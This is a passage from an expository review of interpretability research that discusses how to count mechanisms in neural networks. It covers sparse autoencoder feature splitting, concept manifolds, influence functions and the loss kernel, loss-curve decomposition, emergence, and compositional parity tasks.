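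For most purposes, line breaking seems best described as several mechanisms in sequence, especially as the researchers could change the character count and the characters remaining in separate experiments. A strict rule based on present use would count the ten character-count features as ten mechanisms, because they are active on different inputs. A feature for 35 to 55 characters, for example, is inactive when the line has 120. But the same heads produce the whole curve, and each boundary head applies the same matrices to all of it. There are ten features because one dictionary divides a continuous quantity into ten segments, which is a poor reason to count ten mechanisms.

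It is less clear whether smaller models go through the same steps. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the count in seven open models by fitting a linear formula to their activations. The best *R*² was 0.74 in a Pythia model with 160 million weights, 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.36 in GPT-2. Models in the GPT-2 family also predicted fewer than 20 percent of line breaks correctly. In the other six models, three directions captured at least 94 percent of the variation among the average activations for different counts.

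But T-Tech wrapped every document at 150 characters, so the number of characters already on a line and the number remaining always added up to 150. A formula that predicts one also predicts the other, so the results cannot show whether these models represent the two separately, as Haiku does. They also did not intervene on the activations. Their results suggest that curves for position are common, but not that the small Pythia model in which Michaud and colleagues found their cluster uses Haiku's algorithm.

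### How a larger dictionary splits features

The ten features came from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can describe several layers at once. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation vector *x* into a long list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and then tries to reconstruct *x* from the list:

*f* = σ(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*x* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>),

*x̂* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>.

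Each number in *f* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is that feature's direction. The function σ removes negative values and, in some versions, small positive ones. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ*S*(*f*),

where *S* is a penalty that grows as more features are active, or more strongly active, and λ determines how much the penalty matters. Researchers choose the number of features in advance, just as Michaud and colleagues chose the number of clusters.

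Enlarging the dictionary often causes feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites an example involving base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small dictionary had one feature for base64 text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

Some splits are helpful, such as Barez and colleagues' example of a feature for "bank" that splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But the penalty on active features can also produce features that correspond to nothing new in the network. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A dictionary with room for nine can instead have a feature for each combination, such as "blue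 square", which lowers the penalty because only one is active at a time.

A related problem is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for words starting with S may be inactive on "short" because the dictionary also has a feature for "short" whose direction includes part of the general feature's direction. The general feature then has exceptions that no one would guess from its label.

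Curves could make splitting much worse, because there is no obvious point at which a continuous quantity runs out of segments. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points from a circle and found that the training loss kept falling as dozens of features divided the circle more and more finely. They then modelled a dictionary that has to divide *N* features among many things to represent. The frequencies of these things follow the same power law as in the quanta hypothesis, with an exponent of −(α+1), and the loss from representing any of them with *n* features is *n*^(−β). If β is less than α, the number of things represented at all grows only as

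*N*^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a dictionary ten times as large represents only about 6.3 times as many things, because most of the new features go to curves it already covers. In one simulation with a single common curve, a dictionary of 100 million features represented only 3 million different things. The researchers could not determine whether this happens in real models. When their artificial data varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the loss soon stopped improving and the autoencoders did not tile the shape.

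Haiku's count provides some evidence against endless splitting. Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found features covering very similar ranges of counts in each. They call this way of dividing the curve "in some sense canonical", and suggest that the start of the line acts as an anchor. But the number of features for each range was not stable. Three features covered roughly the same range, 20 to 45 characters. One was active at every line width, one mainly in documents with long lines, and one mainly when the line was nearly full.

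### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested whether a sufficiently large dictionary would contain what they call canonical units. Such units must be unique (there is only one such set), complete (the set leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit consists of smaller ones). They trained eight autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 features.

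The first method, stitching, moves features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If adding a feature reduces the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, the feature supplies missing information. If the error rises, the combined dictionary is probably representing something twice.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they used the cosine between feature directions as a shortcut. Adding a feature usually reduced the error if its cosine with every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7, and they called such features novel. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the smallest. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine with its closest counterparts was only about 0.3. Adding all the novel features reduced the error by almost 10 percent, so the smallest dictionary was incomplete.

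The remaining features mostly covered the same information as features in the smaller dictionary. The researchers swapped these in groups, removing the old features as they added the new ones. They alternated between adding and swapping to move from 768 features to 12,288, and the reconstruction improved on average at both kinds of step. In some groups, a feature in the larger dictionary could resemble several features in the smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square", so these groups did not look like splitting.

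The division into novel and overlapping features again depends on a threshold. For two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, a larger model, the cosine similarity that best separated the two groups was about 0.4 instead of 0.7. The researchers could at least justify each threshold independently, by measuring whether adding a feature helped or hurt.

### Taking features apart

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. This meta-autoencoder reconstructed the 49,152 directions from one of the GPT-2 dictionaries using 2,304 meta-features, with about four active for each direction. The direction for "Albert Einstein" broke down into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

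Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, received descriptions of a feature's meta-features and had to pick that feature from five options. It picked correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 features; random guessing would average 20 percent. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which suggests that large dictionaries partly recombine what smaller ones contain.

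These results are good evidence that many features have meaningful parts, but the decomposition is incomplete. The meta-features explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the direction for Einstein may also include something specific to Einstein. The experiment also examined only the directions, not how GPT-2 uses them. Later layers might use the Einstein direction as a whole, in which case it could be a single unit of the computation even though it resembles a sum. The researchers also had to choose a dictionary size for the meta-autoencoder, so the meta-features need not be atomic either.

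The paper recommends choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. Its tests used single features to detect known properties of a text, such as its language or whether a review was positive, and the best size varied between datasets. The advice is sensible for someone with a task in mind, but it doesn't help a method that isn't designed for a particular task.

### When two features count as the same

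Comparing dictionaries also requires a rule for when features from different dictionaries are the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three rules, based on whether the features have similar directions, are active on the same inputs, or have similar effects on the output when removed. They prove that two features can have identical directions but never be active together, and that features with perpendicular directions can always be active together.

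The choice between comparing features by direction and by activity can matter when a feature splits. Suppose the base64 feature splits into three that keep its direction, and each takes one third of its activity, measured by squared strength. Each new feature then has a similarity of 1 with the old one by direction, but only √(1/3), or about 0.58, by activity. At a threshold of 0.7, the new features count as copies by direction and as novel by activity. Leask and colleagues found that the two measures mostly agreed for similar features in their small GPT-2 dictionaries, so clean splits like this may be uncommon there.

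Sameness may also be a matter of degree. Suvorikova and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, then matched the features' activity to minimise the total difference between two dictionaries. In two dictionaries for a tiny model of children's stories, they found two features that responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". On stories about families, almost 99 percent of the first feature's activity was matched to the second, but this made up only about 55 percent of the second feature's activity. Treating them as one feature would therefore be more accurate for the first than for the second.

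### Keeping several grains at once

One response to splitting is to keep broad and narrow features in the same dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this with nested dictionaries. The smallest might contain the first 1,000 features, the next the first 4,000, and so on up to the full set. During training, each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations using only its own features. The early features therefore have to be broad, and a later feature for "short" can't take over part of "starts with S" without making the smaller dictionaries worse at reconstruction.

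Nesting helps with the problems it was designed for. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites tests on Gemma 2 2B in which nested dictionaries showed substantially less splitting and absorption than other types, and fewer features that combine concepts, such as "blue square", though it says the problems did not disappear. It describes the nested dictionaries' reconstructions as competitive, but *C²R* (2026), which proposes a rival method, says nesting makes reconstruction worse.

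Theory offers less support. *HiPACE* (2026) examines a simple case in which a general feature has several more specific ones beneath it and the smallest dictionary has room for one feature. We need an additional assumption to conclude that this one feature matches the general one, because the average activation in the paper's model of the data mixes the general direction with the specific ones.

According to *Tree SAE* (2026), nested dictionaries contain general and specific features but don't indicate which specific feature belongs under which general one. Researchers also have to choose the dictionaries' sizes, or a distribution from which to draw them. This gives them several levels of detail instead of one, but the network doesn't determine which levels they get.

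### Treating the whole curve as the unit

For the character count, it seems more natural to treat the curve as one thing than to divide it into segments. Gurnee and colleagues say that dividing it imposes a "complexity tax", because ten features and all their interactions with other features are a needlessly complicated description of one rotating curve. But they doubt they would have found the curve without the features. They had first tried to find the count directly and failed, partly because they did not know to distinguish it from the line width. They also knew what a character count was, so they could vary it and plot the result, which is much harder for a quantity that nobody has thought of.

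Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, investigated whether autoencoders can find such curves without this help. Ideally, an autoencoder would represent a curve that fits into three dimensions with only three features, all active along its whole length. At the other extreme, it would use many features, each covering a separate segment. They trained five types of autoencoder, including nested ones, on a layer of Llama 3.1 8B and examined how these represented days of the week, colours, temperatures, years and other quantities.

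On average, the autoencoders spread each curve over many partly redundant features, more than its dimensions required, which the researchers call dilution. For the curve representing calendar years, most autoencoders learned some features for the last digit, which became active every ten years, and others for the decade. No single feature shows that the years form a curve. The main result is an average over all five types of autoencoder, so it doesn't show how much nesting helped.

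The researchers then tried to regroup the features afterwards. Let *s*ᵢ be 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not. They modelled the probability of each pattern of activity as proportional to

exp(Σ_(*i*<*j*) *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σᵢ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ).

The numbers *h*ᵢ account for how often each feature is active by itself. After allowing for the other features, *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Either is evidence that the two features belong to the same curve, since segments far apart on a curve are never active together. Grouping features with strong links of either sign recovered the known curves for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed one the researchers had not looked for, which represents how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Similarity of direction, the measure used for stitching, did not group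 the features correctly.

Bhalla and colleagues still call this approach unreliable, because features that respond to several unrelated things blur the groups. They would prefer a method that looks for curves from the start. *The Geometric Wall* gives another reason to want such a method. It argues that no dictionary of straight directions can fit every layer of a model equally well when the activations curve to different degrees.

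Such a method would still need a rule for whether to count curves separately or together. In Haiku's later layers, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word each have their own curve, and the activations contain the sum of a point from each. When both quantities vary, the sums cover a surface. We could list the two curves separately or the surface as one unit. The surface is better for explaining the final decision, because the boundary between words that fit and words that don't runs across it. But someone explaining how Haiku works out the number of characters remaining needs only the first curve.

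## Grouping predictions by training data and by when they were learned

Gradient clusters and dictionary features both describe a model that has finished training. A historical definition instead groups predictions shaped by the same training examples. A version that is easier to measure groups predictions that improved at the same time during training.

### Tracing predictions to training examples

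The most direct way to find out whether a training example shaped a prediction is to retrain the model without that example. This is rarely practical because it takes so much compute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, checked its results by retraining, which took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

Influence functions, which statisticians introduced in the 1970s, estimate the answer from the trained model alone. Suppose a training example *z* counted slightly more in the training loss, and training then settled at the new minimum. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, give the formula for how fast the loss on another example *z*′ would change:

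−∇ℓ(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of an example's loss at the final weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A negative value means that giving *z* more weight in training would lower the loss on *z*′. Without *H*⁻¹, the formula would reduce to the dot product of the two gradients, which is gradient similarity without the division by their lengths. *H*⁻¹ makes directions in which the loss is flat count more, because retraining can move the weights further along them.

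We could group predictions by listing how much every training example influenced each prediction and comparing the lists. One mechanism would then be whatever produces a set of predictions that the same training examples helped and hurt. If a model had learned two separate copies of one algorithm from two sets of texts, this rule would give two mechanisms, while grouping by shared computation would give one.

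The four-weight network shows that influence also depends on a setting. Suppose its training data contain each of the three inputs once, with small, equal errors at the end. *H* then has no inverse, because some changes to the four weights leave all three outputs the same. Adam and colleagues note that large networks typically have this problem too. A common remedy is to add a number λ to the curvature in every direction. The influence of the *x*₁ example on the prediction for *x*₂, relative to its influence on its own prediction, is then

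λ/(2λ + 3).

With a very large λ this is 0.5, the same as the cosine between the gradients. With λ = 1 it is 0.2, and it goes to 0 as λ approaches 0, for the same reason as with the natural gradient.

In a language model, *H* is far too large to compute. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses a standard approximation called EK-FAC, fitting it separately to each MLP layer it tracks. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) warns that leaving layers out can miss influential texts. A grouping based on MLP layers could also miss what two predictions share in their attention heads.

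*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) also reports that influence in small models seems to depend heavily on shared tokens, while more abstract similarities become important in larger models. Grouping a small model's predictions by influence might therefore produce groups based on tokens, which was also a worry with gradient clusters. The paper also found that repeating the EK-FAC calculation with identical settings sometimes gave different results.

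A more basic difficulty is that the formula uses only the final weights, so it describes a hypothetical retraining, not what happened during training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Hoogland, 2025) found that one example's influence on another can change sign during training and peak sharply when the model enters a new stage. For example, texts about robins might help a model predict texts about salmon while it is learning what animals have in common, then hinder it once it starts learning to tell birds from fish. Whether the predictions about robins and salmon share a history would depend on the stage at which someone measured the influence.

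### Which losses move together

The loss kernel replaces retraining with many small disturbances to the trained weights. Adam and colleagues sample weights *w* near the trained weights *w*\* with a probability proportional to

exp(−β*L*(*w*)) · exp(−γ‖*w* − *w*\*‖²/2).

The first factor favours weights with a low training loss *L*, and the second favours weights close to the original ones. The researchers record the loss on every example at each sampled *w*. The kernel is the covariance between two examples' losses:

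*K*(*z*, *z*′) = Cov[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*z*′; *w*)].

A high value means that the same disturbances tend to damage both predictions. The negative of this covariance is a Bayesian version of the influence function, except that neither example has to come from the training data. The kernel therefore measures whether the model's current handling of two inputs is connected, which is closer to measuring shared parameters than shared training history.

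If two tasks use entirely separate weights, the covariance between their losses should be zero. The researchers tested this on a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with separate input tokens for each operation. Among 10,000 problems, covariances between the two tasks were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. A map of the similarities showed one cluster for addition, one for division and a small third one for dividing zero, where the answer is always zero. The third cluster makes sense because a model can answer those problems without knowing how to divide.

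They also applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier, using 10,000 photographs. Animals separated from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and smaller regions contained dogs, birds or musical instruments. Neighbouring photographs sometimes shared a texture or shape instead of a category. None of this structure existed at the start of training. The broad division appeared first and the finer ones later, so the groups this method finds depend on the stage of training.

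These results show that the kernel can recover sensible groups, but they are weaker evidence about mechanisms. Adam and colleagues did not establish that addition and division used separate weights in their transformer, and a covariance near zero does not imply it. In the four-weight network, with no remaining error and only small disturbances, the correlation between the losses for *x*₁ and *x*₂ is

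(γ/(2γ + 3β))².

This value is 0.25 when β is 0, 0.04 when β equals γ, and almost 0 when β is much larger than γ, even though the two predictions share *a* in every case. When the preference for low loss is strong, the disturbances that remain are mainly those in which changes to *b* and *c* compensate for changes to *a*. The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on γ, and describe the kernel as a way to find related behaviours for further study.

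Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied a related method to a Pythia model with 14 million weights. They measured how individual components of the model responded when a particular token in a particular context counted more in the data. Grouping tokens by these responses gave 510 interpretable clusters, including grammatical patterns, code structure and mathematical notation. Half of them matched features from sparse autoencoders, which suggests that both methods detect some of the same structure. About 250 clusters had no matching feature.

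### Splitting the loss by direction

Grouping predictions by when they improved requires copies of the model saved throughout training, but no estimate of which examples caused the improvement. The simplest version clusters tokens whose loss curves have similar shapes. It works less well for predictions that need several skills, because the model may learn those skills at different times and a single curve combines all the improvements.

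Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra addressed this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* by splitting each curve into parts. If a training step changes the weights by Δ*w*, the change in the loss on a token *x* is approximately

Σ_*b* (*b*·∇ℓ(*x*)) (*b*·Δ*w*),

where the *b* are perpendicular directions of length 1 in weight space. A direction contributes if the step moves the weights along it and the token's loss slopes along it. The researchers also include a small correction for curvature. Adding up one direction's contributions over time gives a separate loss curve for each token in that direction.

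At successive points in training, they chose the directions in which the training loss curved most sharply, and discarded those along which the average loss did not fall. For each remaining direction, they removed the tokens whose loss had risen along it and clustered the rest. A token can therefore belong to several groups, one for each direction, so the method doesn't have to assume that every prediction depends on only one mechanism.

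They first tested it on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Producing each digit of the answer is one skill, and carrying is another. In 358 + 271, the tens add to 12, so the model has to add 1 to the hundreds. Ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but not the carries.

| What the researchers clustered | Largest share of carries in any cluster |
|---|---|
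| Ordinary loss curves | 51.4% |
| Loss changes assigned to individual weights | 79.2% |
| Loss curves split by direction | 97.3% |

The last cluster contained about 74 percent of the carries that the algorithm assigned to any cluster for that direction. This is good evidence that splitting the loss can reveal a skill that ordinary curves hide. Whether the method would have found carrying if nobody had known about it is less clear. The clustering algorithm needs a minimum cluster size, though not a number of clusters, and the researchers chose their settings to get the best results on this task.

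They also tried random perpendicular directions, and carries made up 90.2 percent of the best cluster. Random directions work almost as well, so a direction can separate a skill without being a mechanism for it. Random directions did worse at finding late changes. After step 1,000, when the overall loss had flattened, only 3.1 percent of the clusters from random directions had what the researchers call a hidden breakthrough, compared with 35.5 percent for the chosen directions.

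But a hidden breakthrough in this sense can be gradual. The researchers find the moment when each curve accelerates most and check whether it comes, on average, after step 1,000. A gradual curve also has such a moment, so the percentages measure how late the changes occurred, not how abrupt they were.

For English, the researchers trained a model with 40 million weights on Wikipedia and clustered 12,600 tokens. One cluster contained predictions of "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them. Its loss moved in the opposite direction from the loss of a cluster of similar phrases, such as items in a list. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster that fitted a simple grammatical label. A program proposed the labels from parts of speech, and the researchers refined them by reading the ten most typical examples.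 This check is weaker than the one for carrying because nobody knew in advance which skills the model had learned.

### Whether learning comes in units

If networks learn in discrete units, each unit could be an entry in a list of skills, and researchers would not have to choose how finely to divide the list. The loss curves that Michaud and colleagues examined are mixed evidence for discrete learning, because loss fell sharply on some tokens but gradually on most.

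Some sudden improvements come from the way researchers measure success. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, consider a task with an answer of *L* digits. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability

*p*^*L*.

If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with independent probability *p*, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 raises its accuracy on the whole answer from about 3 to 33 percent, and raising *p* to 0.95 gives 77 percent. A smooth improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden new ability.

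They confirmed this with models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On arithmetic, the jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, even the smallest model turned out to be better than chance. In a large collection of tests, over 92 percent of the sudden improvements that others had reported involved two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

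This is a convincing argument against inferring discrete skills from jumps in accuracy. It is weaker against the quanta hypothesis, which already predicts a smooth average loss. The sharp curves of Michaud and colleagues also plot loss on single tokens, which reflects partial progress. The GPT-3 comparison used only four model sizes, too few to distinguish a steady improvement from several steps.

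The loss can also hide progress. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained networks on sparse parity, where each input is *n* numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of *k* of them. The network has to learn which *k* numbers matter. A guess based on any other set is right only half the time, even if only one of its members is wrong. In most of their networks, the loss stayed almost flat for a long time and then dropped sharply.

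Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily while the loss stayed flat, which suggests that the network was making progress rather than searching at random until it got lucky. A random search would also sometimes succeed almost immediately, and none of a million training runs did.

They also analysed a simplified network that multiplies *k* weighted sums, each of which receives one of the numbers that matter. If the weights on these numbers all equal *w*, training increases them at a rate of

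d*w*/d*t* = *w*^(*k*−1).

With *k* = 3, each doubling of *w* takes half as long as the one before. The weights grow continuously from the beginning, but predictions barely improve until the relevant weights outweigh the irrelevant ones. So when we say the skill was learned depends on whether we look at the loss, which drops abruptly, or the weights, which change gradually.

In 2026, Michaud compared training runs that started from different random seeds and found that some made partial progress where another had jumped. If the jump marked a single quantum, each run should have either learned it or not. Perhaps the predictions depend on several quanta and the other runs had learned only some of them, but that explanation would make almost any curve compatible with the hypothesis.

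Other skills are closer to all or nothing. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The groups remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy.

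They found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model, after resetting its last attention layer and output layer with 80 different seeds and continuing its training. When multiple-choice questions made up a tenth of the new data, some runs never answered in the required format, while others scored at least 25 percent, the rate for random guessing. Losses on these questions again formed two groups. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

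In these experiments, the proportion of successful runs increased gradually with model size, which explains how discrete outcomes can produce a smooth average. But accuracy among the successful runs also rose with size, so success was partly a matter of degree. Zhao and colleagues selected tasks on which earlier studies had found sudden improvements or large differences between runs, so we can't infer from their results how common such skills are.

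Michaud responds to the mixed evidence with a weak quanta hypothesis, on which only some skills are discrete. This fits the experiments better than the original but predicts much less. The derivation of the power law depends on the assumption that every reduction in loss comes from learning a quantum. If some reductions come from gradual improvement, part of the curve needs another explanation. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu offers one that doesn't require discrete skills. A model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and this interference decreases smoothly as models get wider.

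Under the weak hypothesis, a task-agnostic method could use jumps to identify some entries in the list, but it would need another rule for the skills learned gradually.

### Learned together but separable

Even a sharp, repeatable jump need not correspond to one mechanism. Give the four-weight network a fourth input with its own weight:

*y* = *a*·*b*·*x*₁ + *a*·*c*·*x*₂ + *d*·*x*₃ + *e*·*x*₄.

Suppose *d* and *e* start at the same value, *x*₃ and *x*₄ occur equally often and never together, and each training step uses all the data. The two weights then change by the same amount at every step, so the loss curves for *x*₃ and *x*₄ are identical. Grouping by time puts the two predictions together, even though they share no weights. Setting *d* to zero after training changes only the prediction for *x*₃.

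Splitting the loss by direction would separate them if the directions were *d* and *e*. But the loss has the same curvature along both, so an algorithm that looks for the sharpest curvature could instead return the direction in which both weights increase together. All the improvement on both inputs would then occur along that direction, and their loss curves would still be identical.

Language models could learn two separable skills at the same time because both depend on something the model has just learned. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its character count to predict line breaks, and probably also to predict the first word after a line break. Both predictions might improve when the model learns to count, even if the later steps use different attention heads. They can also improve at different times, if a model learns to count early but learns one of the uses much later.

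Repeating the training with different seeds would separate some skills that were learned at the same time by accident, but not those that are always learned together because of the data. Researchers could try to separate those by changing how often each skill is useful. If *x*₃ occurred twice as often as *x*₄, *d* would approach its final value sooner and the two loss curves would separate, although training could still end with exactly the same weights.

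## Skills built from other skills: parity tasks and number names

A model can also learn two skills at different times because one depends on the other, as Haiku's line breaking depends on its character count. A skill that combines other skills is a composite. We could count a composite as a mechanism of its own, or count only its parts and whatever joins them. Nobody knows in advance which parts a language model's skills have, so several researchers have studied composites using artificial tasks whose parts they chose.

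### Three parity tasks

The parity of a set of bits is 1 if the set contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Sparse parity, the task on which Barak and colleagues found hidden progress, asks for the parity of the bits at a few fixed positions. (Their version, with 1s and −1s, is the same task in another notation.)

Multitask parity puts several parity tasks into one dataset. Each input starts with control bits, exactly one of which is 1, to indicate which subtask to solve. The rest are task bits, and each subtask uses its own subset of them.

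The skills in multitask parity are independent by construction. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, write the *k*-th skill as a function that equals 1 or −1, depending on the parity, when control bit *k* is on, and 0 otherwise. Only one control bit is ever on, so the product of two different skills is 0 for every input. In a simplified network with two weights for each skill, every skill then has its own learning curve:

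*R*ₖ(*T*) = *S* / (1 + (*S*/*R*ₖ(0) − 1)·e^(−2η*p*ₖ*ST*)).

Here *R*ₖ is how far the network has learned skill *k* after time *T*, *S* is the value for perfect learning, *p*ₖ is the skill's frequency and η is the size of the training steps. The formula has no term for any other skill. To apply it to an ordinary two-layer network, Nam and colleagues added one constant that slows the curve. They fitted this constant to a network learning a single skill, and the formula then predicted when a network would learn each of five skills.

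Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) removed this independence in *On the creation of narrow AI*. In their compositional parity task, several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the task bits that belong to the active subtasks. No two subtasks share a task bit. Suppose the task bits are 101 111 001, and each of three subtasks uses one block of three bits.

| Control bits | Task bits that matter | Number of 1s | Answer |
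|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | 111 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 101 111 | 5 | 1 |
| 111 | 101 111 001 | 6 | 0 |

A network can find the last answer by computing the parity of all nine bits directly, or by computing the three simple answers, 0, 1 and 1, and taking their parity, which is again 0. Both methods give the same answer for every input, so we can't tell from the answers alone which one the network uses. If it uses the direct method, the composite is a separate mechanism by the criterion of shared computation. If it combines the simple answers, the composite shares three mechanisms with the subtasks and adds only the last step.

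### Learning a composite with and without its parts

The main experiment used 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each, so the composite of all four was the parity of 16 bits. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks with two hidden layers on equal numbers of examples of each subtask and the composite. Of these networks, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples, most within 200 million. When they trained 40 networks on the composite alone, none learned it within 2 billion examples, although these networks saw five times as many composite examples.

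There are about 635,000 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, which helps explain why the composite is hard to learn directly. A network that already has the four simple answers only has to compute the parity of those four.

The researchers suggest that the first hidden layer computes the simple answers and the second combines them. A network with one hidden layer can't do this, because the parity of four answers is not a weighted sum of them, so computing it takes another hidden layer. But 19 of 40 such networks also learned the composite when they trained on its parts, though they took longer. Widening the single layer to match the deeper networks' number of weights did not help, and only 16 of 40 succeeded. So parts can help a network learn a composite without becoming steps in its computation. Perhaps training on the parts simply draws the weights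 towards the relevant positions.

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared parts help a network learn a task. They trained a network on the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. It started to learn the third task almost as soon as it had finished the other two. As a control, they replaced the third task with the parity of four unrelated bits, which the network learned much later. Both versions of the third task involve four bits, so this is good evidence that the shared parts helped.

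The order in which a network learns skills is weaker evidence. The same researchers trained a network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other, and it again made little progress on the second until it had finished the first. They explain this as competition for training. If *u*ᵢ is the fraction of skill *i* that the network has not yet learned and *p*ᵢ is the skill's frequency, their model of the competition is

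d*u*ᵢ/d*t* = −η*p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ / (Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*u*ⱼ + *N*₀),

where *N*₀ stands for training effort that benefits no skill. While a common skill is still mostly unlearned, it makes the denominator large and slows down all the others. For a composite, they multiply the rate by a factor that depends on how far the network has learned the parts. With this model, Liu and colleagues can calculate learning curves from a known graph of dependencies. They describe the reverse problem, inferring the graph from the curves, as extremely challenging, and a task-agnostic method would have to solve the reverse problem.

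### Pruning for one composite

Composites can also overlap in the neurons they use. To test this, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of parity tasks, each containing three subtasks and their composite. The two families had no task bits in common.

They measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the first composite, then pruned neurons, starting with those that mattered least. Next, they retrained the network briefly on the first composite only. The retraining was too short for the network to learn a composite from scratch, so if accuracy recovered, pruning had probably left much of the mechanism in place.

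They pruned as far as they could while still recovering 98 percent accuracy on the first composite. In many networks, they could also recover some of the second composite, although they had kept neurons only for their effect on the first. In others, they could recover none of it, and the result depended heavily on the random seed. Some neurons mattered for subtasks in both families.

By the criterion of shared parameters, then, the two composites overlap in some networks and hardly at all in others, even though the task is the same. The overlap also seems to be avoidable. The researchers trained the networks further on the first composite with a penalty on

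Σ_*g* √(Σ_(*i*∈*g*) θᵢ²),

where each group *g* contains the weights going into and out of one neuron. This penalty favours networks in which many neurons have no weights at all. Afterwards they could prune more neurons without losing the first composite, and they could not recover the second at any level of pruning. They acknowledge that their way of choosing neurons was simple and that a better one might have separated the skills without the penalty.

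The pruning results don't show whether a composite uses the answers to its subtasks. To find out, researchers would have to change one of those answers inside the network and check whether the composite answer changes too.

### Defining a unit by how a model learns it

The quanta hypothesis of 2023 treated skills as independent. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend it to skills that build on one another. They propose that a function is primitive, or counts as one unit, only if the model "acquires it as one coordinated functional change". Whether a function is primitive therefore depends on how a particular model learned it. The parity of four bits is one unit in a network that learns it in a single change, but it involves three units in a network that first learns two parities of two bits and then combines them.

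The theory assumes that a model either has a unit or doesn't, and that each input either needs a unit or doesn't. The researchers derive the order of learning from these assumptions. The first assumption is doubtful for some skills because the evidence on discrete learning is mixed.

Let *p* be the demand for a unit, the fraction of training examples that need it. Let *s* be how strongly those examples push the weights towards it on average, and η the step size. If other examples push in no particular direction, each training step makes progress of about η*ps*. If the unit needs a total progress of *d*, the model learns it in about

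*d*/(η*ps*) = κ/(η*p*)

steps, where κ = *d*/*s* is the unit's conditional complexity. It is conditional because both *d* and *s* depend on what the model has already learned. For example, computing *x*⁸ may be hard to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square a number, since it only has to square three times. The ratio *p*/κ is the unit's priority, and the model should learn the available unit with the highest priority first.

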